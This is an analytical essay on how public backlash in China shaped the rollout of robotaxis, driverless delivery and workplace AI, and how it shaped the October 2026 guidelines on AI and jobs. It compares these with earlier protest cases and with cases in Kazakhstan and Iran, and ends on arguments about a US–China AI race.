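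One of the first new permits went to the self-driving company Momenta for road tests in Shenzhen, which had just revised its rules to encourage fully driverless testing (Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026)). The permit did not allow paid rides without a safety driver, and each city still had to carry out its own safety assessment (Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026)).

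Baidu returned to Wuhan quietly and only partially. Residents had seen its cars since early July, some with safety drivers, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In August people could book rides in the city's economic development zone and in Caidian and Hanyang districts, ifeng reported. The cars kept mainly to suburban roads, and in Caidian some users waited a long time without getting one.

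The carmaker XPeng did better in Guangzhou. Its permit covers public demonstration rides throughout the city, at first for people with an invitation code, according to *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026).

### How much public mood mattered in 2026

Public anger about jobs probably played only a small part in the 2026 freeze. The cars had failed, trapping passengers and blocking main roads. Regulators ordered a safety review, and permits resumed soon after it finished. A draft national standard completed in June requires a car to handle a lost connection by itself, which addresses the reported fault but does not help taxi drivers.

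Democratic governments also stop robotaxis for safety reasons. California suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023 after several collisions. Gioino contrasts Beijing's reaction with the lack of federal regulation after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's robotaxis blocking roads and emergency vehicles. But the United States has no federal safety law for self-driving cars, so the difference may have more to do with each government's legal powers than with its fear of the public.

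The public mood may still have made Chinese regulators more cautious. Bloomberg described Beijing as weighing safety and public resentment over AI-related job losses against its wish to beat the United States in self-driving cars. Keeping Baidu's cars on quieter roads suits officials worried about traffic as well as those worried about taxi drivers, so the partial return doesn't show which worry mattered more.

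### Delivery vans and couriers

Officials may also be restraining driverless deliveries. In November 2025 an industry representative in Beijing told Scanlon that Meituan had limited the number of its driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect its millions of couriers. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and Meituan could have had commercial reasons for the limit.

The Economist's report from Qingdao, in Shandong province, makes the claim somewhat more believable. Neolix has put about 1,200 driverless vans on the city's roads and hopes to have 4,000 there by the end of 2026. Provincial officials want as many as 15,000 driverless vehicles across Shandong by the end of 2027. Neolix carries goods between businesses, such as meat from markets to restaurants. Many of the people who do this work are in their 60s, and few young people want to replace them. A Neolix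 executive, who has an interest in saying so, told The Economist that the city was not worried about unemployment.

Home-delivery couriers are mostly younger, many have lost other jobs, and they have often gone on strike. If officials restrain Meituan but encourage Neolix, the likelihood of protest would explain the difference. Even in Qingdao, though, the vans have caused traffic jams, and the city limits their deliveries to off-peak daytime hours.

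Meituan is still pursuing automation. It thinks drones could eventually handle 10 percent of China's instant food deliveries, and it has started training couriers in Shanghai to load and monitor them. That team has only about 200 people so far.

### The time lost

The 2024 freeze held up permits for nearly half a year and the 2026 freeze for about three months. Together they covered eight or nine months of the two years to July 2026, and perhaps six of those months were due to backlash. Wuhan also lost four months of service after the outage.

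The freeze that followed the backlash seems to have done little to Baidu's fleet in Wuhan.

| Date | Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 400 to 500 | Sixth Tone, CNN |
| Late 2024 | More than 1,000 | Caixin Global |
| Before the outage in March 2026 | About 1,000 | The Economist |
| April to July 2026 | No public service | ifeng |
| August 2026 | Partial service, fleet size unpublished | FintecDaily |

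The fleet roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, as Baidu had planned before the dispute. Baidu may already have held permits for the extra cars, or the freeze may have been looser than reported. A taxi company had asked for tighter limits on robotaxis, but by the end of the year its drivers were competing with about twice as many. The delay probably hurt companies more in cities where they were still waiting to start service.

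The fleet then stayed at about 1,000 for more than a year, although permits were available again. The Economist attributes slow fleet growth in Chinese cities generally to congestion and technical glitches. An informal cap to placate drivers could also explain the plateau, but there is no direct evidence of one.

The industry kept expanding elsewhere. In May 2026, while permits were still frozen, The Economist reported that China was expected to have 14,000 robotaxis by the end of the year. Goldman Sachs forecast more than 700,000 within five years, or 12 percent of all ride-hailing vehicles. At that scale, drivers would lose far more work than they did in 2024, when 500 robotaxis started a national argument.

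## Workers replaced by AI

Regulators could slow Baidu's robotaxis by withholding permits, but a Chinese company does not usually need a permit to install software that does an employee's job. Workers replaced this way have mostly challenged their dismissals individually, through labour arbitration and the courts, and several have won. The central government has since published guidelines on protecting jobs from AI, while still urging every industry to adopt it.

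### The AI Plus targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus plan in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for an adoption rate for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

Scanlon describes these figures as AI adoption across key sectors, but in the Chinese text they measure how widely people use smart devices, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and similar applications. Someone who talks to an AI assistant on a new phone might count towards the 70 percent, so China could perhaps meet the target without companies replacing many workers.

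Beijing has strong economic reasons to want fast AI adoption, since the working-age population is shrinking and consumers are spending little. But the party also depends on what Scanlon calls a tacit bargain, in which people accept its rule in exchange for rising living standards. Mass layoffs would break that bargain for the people who lost their jobs.

### Unemployment so far

In August 2026, unemployment among young people who were not students matched the record set a year earlier under the current method (Cheng, 2026, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*). It had eased by October, according to statistics bureau figures in TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

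| Urban unemployment rate | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24, excluding students | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Ages 25–29, excluding students | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Ages 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Overall | 5.3% | 5.1% |

There is no sign in these figures that AI has pushed up unemployment. The youth rate tends to peak in August, when new graduates start looking for work, and the 2026 peak was no higher than 2025's. The overall rate averaged 5.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). However, a graduate who delivers meals while looking for an office job counts as employed, so the official rate may not reflect some of the damage.

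Some companies already use AI "digital humans" as staff. In figures from the recruitment site Zhaopin, 10.3 percent of workers said their company had them, according to Workers' Daily's *岗位被AI替代,公司把我解雇了!*. Almost half of these programs sold goods on livestreams, answered customers or did similar jobs.

### What people think of AI

A 2025 central bank survey found confidence about employment at a record low, but Scanlon cautions that the cause is unclear, since a weak economy would produce much the same answers without AI.

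Enthusiasm for AI tools is also hard to interpret. In early 2026 many Chinese people rushed to try an AI agent called OpenClaw. Sheehan quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who attributed the craze to panic about careers, because Chinese media kept telling people that learning the latest tool would get them a well-paid job. If Zhao is right, people may adopt AI quickly because they are afraid of it, and high usage would be weak evidence of public support.

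State media have tried to calm people down. In March 2026 the *People's Daily* argued that AI was not taking away people's livelihoods, and *Science and Technology Daily* told online platforms to stop promoting the idea that anyone who doesn't use AI will fall behind.

People who advise the government also seem to have become more worried about job losses, which rose from sixth to second place among AI risks in a small ranking exercise by Sheehan. He asked them about the coming decade, so their answers are forecasts. He warns of selection bias, and the participants may not have revealed their real views. With such a small group, a few changed answers could also move a risk several places.

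Sheehan thinks Chinese officials were relaxed at first about AI replacing workers because of what they saw between 1980 and 2020, when China's output per person grew 25-fold and most people whose work disappeared ended up better off.

### How Liu won

Liu had spent years collecting map data by hand for a Beijing technology company. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and closed Liu's department. It dismissed Liu at the end of the year.

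China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that the two sides can no longer carry it out. The company argued that AI was such a change. Liu took the case to an arbitration committee, as Chinese workers must before they can go to court. Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025) sets out the committee's reasoning.

The committee started with local guidance, which defines a major change as one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract. The change must also make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so expensive that enforcing them would be plainly unfair. The guidance gives examples such as a natural disaster, or a new law that forces a company to move or stop production. The committee concluded that a company can neither predict nor prevent these events.

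A committee found that a company had unlawfully dismissed an employee, Liu, after adopting AI, and the company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. The committee reasoned that adopting AI did not justify the dismissal, because the company had chosen to do so in order to compete. New technology was a normal business risk, which the company had passed on to Liu.

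This argument is stronger on control than on foresight. Liu joined the company in 2009 (Caixin Global, *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, 2026), when few people would have predicted that AI would collect map data. Even the control argument weakens if every rival adopts AI, since a company that refuses may go out of business.

Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model case in December 2025. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the city's arbitrators would use it as a reference and that arbitrators in other provinces, especially in the north, might follow it.

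### Hangzhou and Guangzhou

Courts in two other cities have reached the same conclusion. In Hangzhou, a man named Zhou supervised the checking of answers written by AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. When AI took over the checking, his employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. He won in arbitration, in the district court and on appeal, and received more than 260,000 yuan.

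The appeal court wrote that AI should liberate labour, promote employment and improve people's lives (The Star, *Fired over AI, vindicated by court*, 2026). It also found the 40 percent pay cut unreasonable (Pak, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026).

A Guangzhou company dismissed a graphic designer after it started using AI to draw. The appeal court there noted that the company still employed other designers, so the need for design work had not disappeared. The company had also offered no training in the new tools and had negotiated only about severance pay.

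In the legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查*, Zhang Ying (2026) draws a common test from the three cases, under which a company must prove that the job is permanently gone, that it tried retraining and transfers, and that it made the worker a reasonable offer.

These workers did better than most people who complained about a new technology, partly because they could cite a law and were asking one company for money, not asking the state to give up a policy.

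### Ways round the rulings

An employer can avoid this test by not mentioning AI. Zhang Ying points out that courts examine the reason a company gives for a dismissal, so a company that cites poor performance or a reorganisation mainly has to show that it followed the right procedure. Companies that admit they are replacing people with AI are therefore more likely to lose in court than those that hide it.

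The rulings also offer workers little help when AI reduces the number of people needed for a job without eliminating it. If three people using AI can do the work of ten, the company can cut the other seven positions gradually by letting short-term contracts run out or leaving vacancies unfilled. There is then no dismissal for a court to review.

Many workers never complain. Users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu told each other that arbitration is tedious and that a record of it could put off future employers. Sheehan had the same impression from his years in Chinese companies, until a friend told him that such cases are common and that workers often win. Zhou won but went more than a year without finding a comparable job.

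Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow layoffs and buy time. That would explain why officials publicised them without closing the loopholes.

### The October 2026 guidelines

On October 23, 2026, the General Office of China's State Council published guidelines on AI and jobs, dated October 16. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that the guidelines are meant to enable intervention before layoffs happen. The full Chinese text lists 18 tasks in six areas.

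| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Creating jobs | 1. New AI industries; 2. Small firms; 3. Start-ups; 4. New occupations |
| Upgrading industry | 5. People and machines working together; 6. Slowing the replacement of workers; 7. Assessing risks to jobs |
| Skills | 8. University and vocational courses; 9. Training programmes |
| Employment services | 10. Using AI to deliver employment policy; 11. Better job-matching; 12. Help for people who change jobs |
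| Rights and income | 13. Labour rights; 14. Social insurance for flexible workers; 15. Pay and sharing the gains |
| Monitoring | 16. Early warning; 17. Research; 18. Emergency plans |

Only tasks 6 and 7 deal directly with how fast AI replaces people. Most of the others are about creating jobs, training workers and helping those who have already lost out.

Under Task 6, officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, they should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of its use, to limit the effect on workers. The guidelines do not list these industries or set any limits. Task 6 also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn workers before a large AI rollout and help them move to other work, but it doesn't specify how long the period should last.

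#### What is binding

Such guidelines are neither laws nor administrative regulations, and Zhang Ying notes that these create no new legal duties for companies and set no penalties. Officials have firmer instructions but still have plenty of discretion.

| Measure | Who should act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks when reviewing AI projects that could cause large job losses, in industries with controlled market access | Officials | Instruction, with no definition of "large" |
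| Assess other AI projects | Officials | At their discretion |
| Be prudent in labour-intensive industries | Officials | General guidance |
| Give notice and help with new jobs | Companies | Encouragement |
| Pay unemployment benefits promptly and in full | Officials | Existing entitlement |
| Respect pay, rest and safety rules | Companies | Existing law |
| Include AI in plans for mass unemployment | Officials | Instruction |

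The measure in the first row matters most because it adds a check before an AI project goes ahead. Robotaxis need official permits, for example, so a city reviewing a new fleet might now have to consider taxi drivers' jobs. But a bank that replaces its call centre with software might face no review.

### How the risk assessments developed

Chinese officials have been working towards these assessments for more than a year. The AI Plus plan called for them in August 2025, in a passage that Sheehan at first dismissed as vague. A few months later a standards group issued general, voluntary national guidance on how to conduct them for generative AI. In June 2026 a five-year employment plan extended the idea to major policies and projects of every kind.

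China has turned loose requirements into strict ones before. Sheehan gives the example of labels on AI-generated content. They first appeared in a 2021 regulation that officials hardly enforced, then became a detailed mandate in 2025. Zhang Ying expects job assessments to become a practical requirement within a year or two and advises companies to start keeping records now.

Local labour and planning departments are supposed to implement the guidelines, but by early December no province or city appeared to have published its own rules. On the scale of outcomes, the use of AI at work therefore counts as continued, with compensation for the few workers who sued and won.

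### Does Beijing want to slow down?

In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) reads the line about labour-intensive industries as the first unequivocal call from such a senior body to slow AI adoption. A commentary in Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee, rejected that reading two weeks after the guidelines came out, arguing that easing the impact on jobs means making sure workers prepare earlier, not slowing AI down.

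The two readings are partly compatible. The heading of task 6 is about slowing the replacement of workers, but the text under it tells officials to watch the pace of AI itself in some industries. Farquharson describes the overall stance as strongly in favour of spreading AI. On October 21, two days before the guidelines came out, the general offices of the party and the State Council called for the full implementation of AI Plus, according to a headline in National Business Daily. A local official who reads both documents would probably conclude that the priority is to adopt AI, provided this doesn't cause visible layoffs.

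### AI-made short dramas

Short dramas are serials made for phones, with episodes a few minutes long. Officials saw AI versions as a source of new jobs. The government supported AI content with grants and subsidies, and state media praised the industry as an employer.

According to Farquharson, audiences turned against AI dramas after producers made too many of them. Young people asked on social media whether further automation would soon remove those jobs too. Officials have recently supported human actors.

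Farquharson sees this as the kind of partial adjustment China makes when any industry produces too much, not as a retreat from AI. That seems right, since an oversupply of dramas would have worried officials even if viewers had liked them. The complaints may have affected whom the state chose to help, but officials allowed AI dramas to continue.

### Who would pay for retraining

The guidelines rely heavily on retraining but specify no funding for it. In China's last big programme for displaced workers, the central government committed 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020 to support an estimated 1.3 million coal workers, according to Stephen G. That is about 77,000 yuan each, and it expected local governments to contribute similar amounts. At the same rate, helping 10 million people would cost the central government 770 billion yuan.

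The coal programme also had advantages that an AI programme may lack. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, new chemical plants hired many of the former miners, and there were no reports of petitions. It is less clear who would hire large numbers of replaced office workers. Local governments are also poorer now. Stephen G. describes local civil servants who used to count on at least six months' wages a year and now count on three.

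Xi Jinping's views are another obstacle to generous support. In a 2021 speech he warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, argued in February 2026 for more social spending and for exploring a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The guidelines include no basic income or other new cash benefit.

The new jobs may also disappoint people. Officials want more data labellers and "AI trainers", who prepare material for AI systems and correct their output. Farquharson reports complaints on social media about low pay, dull tasks and training certificates that employers ignore. AI replaced Zhou in a similar job, checking AI answers.

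Retraining workers can be hard even for a rich company such as JD.com, a large online retailer. In June 2026 it announced that it would send 700,000 delivery and other front-line workers to vocational schools to learn to repair and maintain robots. Zhang Ying estimates that there will be about 10,000 repair jobs, or one for every 70 workers.

### Competitive pressure

A company that follows the guidelines closely will have higher costs than rivals that ignore them. Delivery platforms faced the same problem, which made them reluctant to be the first to relax their deadlines. Farquharson describes firms with thin profits that see AI as a way to cut costs. Many Chinese economists fear a vicious circle in which companies replace workers, those workers spend less, and falling sales push companies to replace more people.

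Stricter rules would spread the burden of layoffs. In 2025 Lü Guoquan, a senior official in the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, pointed to foreign practices that China could copy, including a ban on replacing more than 30 percent of workers in any one type of job and an extra tax of 0.5 to 3 percent to fund unemployment benefits. The same year Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek, proposed special insurance and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The guidelines include a buffer period similar to Liu's but don't fix its length. The State Council adopted none of the limits or taxes Lü described.

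Low wages give China some protection for now. A clothing manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that his automated production line was idle because it cost too much to start up, and that his experienced workers made better clothes. This protection will weaken as machines get cheaper and better, and it does little for well-paid office staff like Zhou.

### Anger or foresight

Chinese officials and state media prefer to describe the guidelines as planning ahead. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that they were forward-looking and that there was no need to exaggerate anxiety about AI. Some evidence supports this view. Cai Fang (2025), in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, had already argued that the wish to replace workers should not drive AI development. The government also acted while unemployment figures were stable, which is consistent with planning ahead.

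Public fear probably affected the timing of official measures. Sheehan's contacts credit the dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan with making officials take the replacement of workers by AI seriously, and every major measure came after it. Cai Fang's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* also responds to growing public concern.

Nobody has published an inside account of how officials drafted the October guidelines. The evidence that public backlash shaped them is therefore weaker than for the 2022 algorithm rules, where advisers told Sheehan that an article on delivery riders had led to the passage on workers. There also seems to be no record of a large protest over AI layoffs. Officials have faced lawsuits, worried posts and one argument about robotaxis, which is much less pressure than the crowds that stopped chemical plants.

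The best explanation is that officials are trying to prevent anger they expect. The guidelines place AI within existing plans for mass unemployment and tell departments to handle labour disputes over AI jointly, which is ordinary stability maintenance. This motive could make the protections fragile, because officials who mainly want to avoid protests can relax if workers stay quiet, even if many lose their jobs.

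## What decides whether backlash works

Several differences between the seven cases might explain why some groups won much more than others. People in Xiamen got a chemical plant moved, for example, while workers who lost their jobs to AI won compensation one at a time. Facial recognition and health codes each have two rows below because officials treated two uses of each technology very differently. The entries for visibility and cost are rough judgements, since nobody has measured either.

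| Case | Who bore the harm | How visible it was | Could they gather? | Cost of conceding | Beijing's position | Tool of political control? | Outcome and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PX plants | Neighbours | High after leaks and explosions | Yes | Low before construction, high once running | Wanted more PX, but not at every site | No | Xiamen's moved; Ningbo's cancelled, though a rival opened one in 2015; Dalian's expanded |
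| Modified rice | Consumers, who feared harm | Low, with no proven injury | Mostly online | Low, as rice was plentiful | Backed research, divided over sale | No | Delayed since 2009 |
| Face scans by companies | Customers and residents | Moderate, as leaks happen out of sight | Rarely | Low | Backed limits | No | Redesigned; national rules since 2021, patchy enforcement |
| Facial recognition by police | Anyone the police watch | Low | Rarely, on this issue | High | Strong support | Yes | Expanded |
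| City health scores | Residents of Hangzhou and Suzhou | Low, as they were barely in use | Online | Low | No public support | Partly | Cancelled within days, apparently for good |
| Compulsory health codes | Nearly everyone | High | Yes, in at least 39 cities | High, but falling by late 2022 | Strong support until the last days | Yes | Cancelled after almost three years |
| Delivery algorithms | Riders | High | Partly; police detained an organiser | Moderate, and companies paid | Turned against platforms in 2020 | No | Redesigned slowly, 2020–2026 |
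| Robotaxis in 2024 | Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | High | Yes, but no confirmed strike | Low for a pause | Strong support | No | Delayed for about half a year |
| AI replacing staff | Dismissed workers | Low | Rarely | Low per worker, high for a general halt | Wants fast adoption and stable jobs | No | Continued, with compensation for those who sued |

### The four conditions beyond chemical plants

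Li and colleagues compared ten conflicts over PX plants and incinerators on four factors: how big the protest was, whether anyone was hurt, how far the project had got and whether Beijing backed it. These factors predict the outcome well in cases that resemble a proposed plant. The health scores in Hangzhou and Suzhou were at an early stage and had no public support from Beijing, and both cities quickly dropped them. Police facial recognition had Beijing's support and was already in use, and nobody rioted over the cameras. In the ten conflicts, the decision never changed when those conditions were combined.

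China dropped most of its compulsory health codes within two weeks of the November 2022 protests, although Beijing supported the codes, the whole country was using them and the protests were mostly peaceful. This is the clearest case in which those three conditions fail to predict the outcome, since they suggest the government should have kept the codes. In a dispute over an incinerator, local officials look to Beijing to see how much room they have. The health code protesters, however, opposed Beijing's own policy, and Beijing's support for it changed.

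None of the study's ten conflicts had the combination seen with company face scans and delivery apps, which were in wide use, met mostly peaceful opposition and involved companies that Beijing did not defend. Li and colleagues' method also produced a much shorter rule, in which a lack of central support was enough for a concession, but they set it aside as unrealistically simple. The shorter rule fits both cases, but it is close to circular here because the central government itself wrote the rules that count as the concession.

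Judging Beijing's position can be hard even for a single plant. The researchers inferred Beijing's support for Dalian's plant from a statement by the national planning agency, which blamed the protest on unsafe PX production, but a reader could also take that as criticism of the plant.

Robotaxis show the limits of coding outcomes as yes or no. Beijing supported them and they were already running, so the study's pattern predicts that they would continue, and Baidu's fleet in Wuhan did double. But regulators held up new permits for about half a year. Yes-or-no coding suits a factory better than a fleet of cars or an app, which officials can slow down or adjust.

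### Cheap retreats and visible losers

Officials might concede mainly when the people harmed are easy to see and officials give up little by backing down. Sorting the cases by these two features partly supports this idea.

| | Retreat was cheap | Retreat was costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm was easy to see** | PX plants before construction: moved or cancelled; robotaxis: paused | Dalian's plant: expanded; delivery algorithms: slowly redesigned; compulsory health codes: cancelled after almost three years |
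| **Harm was hard to see** | Modified rice: delayed; company face scans: restricted; city health scores: cancelled | Police facial recognition: expanded; AI replacing staff: continued |

Every case in which backing down was easy ended in some concession, whether or not the harm was visible. Officials have held back genetically modified rice for 17 years, although nobody could point to anyone it had made ill. Visible harm seems to matter more when backing down is difficult. Delivery riders and people under lockdown, whose hardship was easy to see, eventually got changes, while police cameras and workplace AI continued to spread.

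Whether backlash works also depends on who bears the burden of the concessions. With face scans, late fines and AI dismissals, the state could take credit for protecting people while a zoo, a property manager, a delivery platform or an employer bore most of the burden. But companies can delay making the changes, as the delivery platforms did over late fines.

People who can gather in one place can more easily make themselves visible. Building sites accounted for 52.8 percent of workers' protests in the third quarter of 2026, far above construction's share of non-farm jobs, according to 吳賜山. Building workers share an employer, a workplace and often the same unpaid wages. Construction firms are also in deep financial trouble, so the figure partly reflects how often they fail to pay. Still, a person like Zhou, whose employer replaced him with AI in Hangzhou, has no crowd of colleagues in the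 same position to gather with.

A protest can also worry officials in other cities. *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, a study of 13.2 billion microblog posts from 2009 to 2017, found that despite censorship, social media spread protests and strikes between cities and between causes, for instance from corruption to the environment. The risk of such spread may be why Wuxi gave up an incinerator it had already built, despite the expense. A coordinator at a Beijing environmental group told Li and colleagues that if the city had pressed on, people across China might have started discussing its violent clash with residents.

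Political control explains some of what the state refused to give up. Police kept buying facial recognition, and they kept using phone location data after the health codes ended. But this explanation is hard to separate from how much the state would lose by giving up a technology, because a government that relies on a tool to control people would lose a lot without it. The health codes show that a state can give up a tool of control when keeping it does too much harm. They helped officials stop bank customers from protesting, but by December 2022 they were part of a policy that was badly damaging the economy and failing to stop the virus.

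The cases were sorted with their outcomes already known, which is an obvious weakness. They also include none in which the people who lost out were visible and officials had little to lose by backing down, but did nothing. Such cases must exist, but they are the least likely to be recorded.

### The protests that leave no record

*CASM* (Zhang and Pan 2019) describes a dataset that gives some idea of how much is missing. Zhang and Pan started with a list of protests that two Chinese activists, Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, had compiled from social media. They took the 50 most common words in the list and collected 9.5 million Weibo posts containing at least one of them. Most were irrelevant because the same words also appear in posts about other things. Software trained on text and images picked out 508,707 posts that probably described real gatherings of three or more people. Zhang and Pan counted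 posts from the same place on the same day as one event, which gave 136,330 events between January 2010 and June 2017.

Zhang and Pan compared their dataset with five others for the first half of 2016.

| Dataset | Main source | Events, January–June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Li's list | Social media | 11,085 |
| Zhang and Pan's | Weibo | 10,499 |
| China Labour Bulletin | Mixed, labour protests only | 1,455 |
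| GDELT | International news | 299 |
| WiseNews | Chinese-language newspapers | 276 |
| ICEWS | International news | 25 |

Weibo yielded about 35 times as many events as GDELT, the news database that Beraja and colleagues used to study police purchases of facial recognition. Among events that the researchers could match to an issue, environmental protests made up 15 percent in GDELT but only 3 percent on Weibo. Foreign news therefore makes conflicts like those over PX look more typical of Chinese protest than they are. If the 3 percent held for all the Weibo events, there would have been about 300 environmental protests in six months, compared with the ten conflicts from seven years that Li and colleagues studied.

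Zhang and Pan's Weibo data miss most protests in Tibet and Xinjiang. The data include only 56 percent of the events in GDELT, largely because foreign reporters concentrate on ethnic and religious conflict. Zhang and Pan also discarded almost half of the posts because they could not tell where the events had happened. Their definition of protest excludes anger that stays online, so the arguments over genetically modified rice and Hangzhou's health score would not count. They classified protests by form and issue but not by result, so the dataset cannot show how often protests succeeded.

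Reported protests are also unrepresentative. Zhang, Lu and Bai (2023), in *Selection and Description Bias in Protest Reporting by Government and News Media*, used the same dataset to check which protests official accounts mentioned on Weibo. News media accounts covered 6.3 percent of them and government accounts 0.4 percent. News accounts tended to avoid protests aimed at the government, and government accounts avoided violent ones. The paper also cites Cai's finding that media exposure is among the strongest predictors of a protest's success, because it pushes higher-level officials to intervene. Cases drawn from the news will therefore overrepresent successful protests, partly because the coverage helped them succeed.

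Censors remove evidence of protesters' defeats more often than other evidence of protest. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) found that two-thirds of 2,970 protest posts on Douyin from the second half of 2025 had gone by January, including 81 percent of those showing violence against protesters and 78 percent of those showing detentions. Censors have also removed posts about self-driving car crashes after the posts attracted wide attention, according to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026).

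Compiling the records is also dangerous. Police detained Lu and Li in June 2016, and a court later sentenced Lu to four years in prison. In September 2026 the citizen journalist Feng Rui, known as Xiao Wu, disappeared. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that police in Guangzhou are thought to have detained him over a review of labour-rights incidents in 2025.

### What officials give as their reasons

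Even a well-documented concession may have had a cause other than backlash. Officials may credit the public for a choice they made on other grounds, because listening to people sounds better than protecting an industry or running out of money. They may have done this when they cited "low public acceptance" for delaying the foreign soybean.

It is also unclear how much public backlash influenced the October 2026 guidelines on AI and jobs. Semafor's *China tries to balance AI push with job displacement fears* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a vice premier was "shaken" when China's largest employers warned him about AI's likely effect on their workforces. Sheehan had separately heard a rumour, which he treats with caution, that Vice Premier He Lifeng was worried and had commissioned a study. If employers' private warnings alarmed the leadership most, the angry posts about robotaxis in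 Wuhan mattered less than Sheehan's contacts believe.

Officials who have given in to a protest can also have the opposite motive, to deny that it worked, because admitting it may encourage the next one. No top Chinese leader credited the November 2022 protests with ending zero-COVID. These two motives distort the record in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is stronger overall.

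### Kazakhstan's internet certificate

Kazakhstan's government denied that it had retreated. In July 2019, the country's internet and phone companies began texting customers to install a state-issued "security certificate". Browsers use certificates to check that they have a private connection to the real website. Installing this one allowed the government to intercept a customer's traffic, decrypt and read it, and send it on.

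The messages came weeks after large protests around the June presidential election (bne IntelliNews, *Kazakhstan attempts to spy on citizens’ web use*, 2019). CPJ, an American press freedom organisation, cites researchers who found that the system was intercepting a fraction of the traffic through Kazakhstan's largest internet provider. It targeted 37 domains, including Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Affected users could not open those sites unless they allowed the interception, so the harm was immediate and easy to understand.

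After two weeks of uproar on social media, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called off the interception of encrypted traffic on August 6, according to Global Voices' *Kazakhstan pauses interception of encrypted traffic, but for how long?* (2019). He said that the security service had been running a test on his orders, that it had gone well and nobody needed to worry. An earlier plan, announced in 2015, had also been quietly dropped.

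Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate later in August. EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that the interception had already stopped by then, so the block did not cause the retreat, although officials may have expected the companies to act. The timing makes public anger the most likely reason, but technical problems could have contributed.

This case counts against the idea that authoritarian governments never give up tools of control. The system was a few weeks old and covered little traffic, so the government lost little by dropping it. But it kept the law behind the system and said it might use the certificate again. In December 2020 it told people in the capital to install a new one as part of a "cybersecurity exercise", and the browser makers blocked that too. The certificate counts as delayed on the scale of outcomes.

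### Iran's headscarf rules and cameras

Iran's government gave way on a law but kept the technology that enforces the underlying dress rules. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, 22, died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. Security forces killed hundreds of people. The following April, police announced that they would use cameras to identify women with uncovered hair and text them warnings.

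Iran's parliament passed a hijab law with much heavier penalties, including large fines and prison terms. The country's top security council suspended it in December 2024, just before it was due to take effect. Three months later, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the authorities were using drones, facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university and an app for reporting uncovered women in cars.

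Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reported in June 2026 that street patrols had largely vanished and uncovered hair was common, though the change was uneven and the older law still applied. AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) attributes the easing to a wish to keep the peace during war and economic hardship. Stephen's *Iran's women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them* also points to fear of another wave of protests like those of 2022.

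The government gave up little by suspending the new law because the older one stayed in force. Withdrawing patrols also removed the scenes most likely to draw a crowd, such as officers forcing a woman into a van. Text messages reach each woman privately. Chinese officials made a similar distinction with facial recognition.

Iranian women could break the rule every day without organising, and so many did that it became hard to enforce. Most of the Chinese groups lacked this advantage. Taxi drivers in Wuhan, for example, had no equivalent way to refuse robotaxis.

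The concession may not last. Iran's judiciary chief has demanded stricter enforcement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*. *Tehran Prosecutor Ali Salehi orders Hijab In Iran enforcement in Tehran* (Powell, 2026) reports that by August the authorities had closed venues in more than 15 cities and were pushing to revive the suspended law. It is unclear how widely police still use the cameras. If the war is the main reason for the government's restraint, enforcement could return when the war ends.

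## The assumption that China can race unopposed

Chinese officials have paused, moved or redesigned several technologies after people objected to them. Many American arguments against slowing AI development in the United States leave this out. They are based on the assumption that China pursues AI leadership as a single decision-maker with no domestic opposition to slow it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work as well as people can, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass people. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the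 Gulf War. He expects China to compete by stealing algorithms and building faster. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects waited years for permits.

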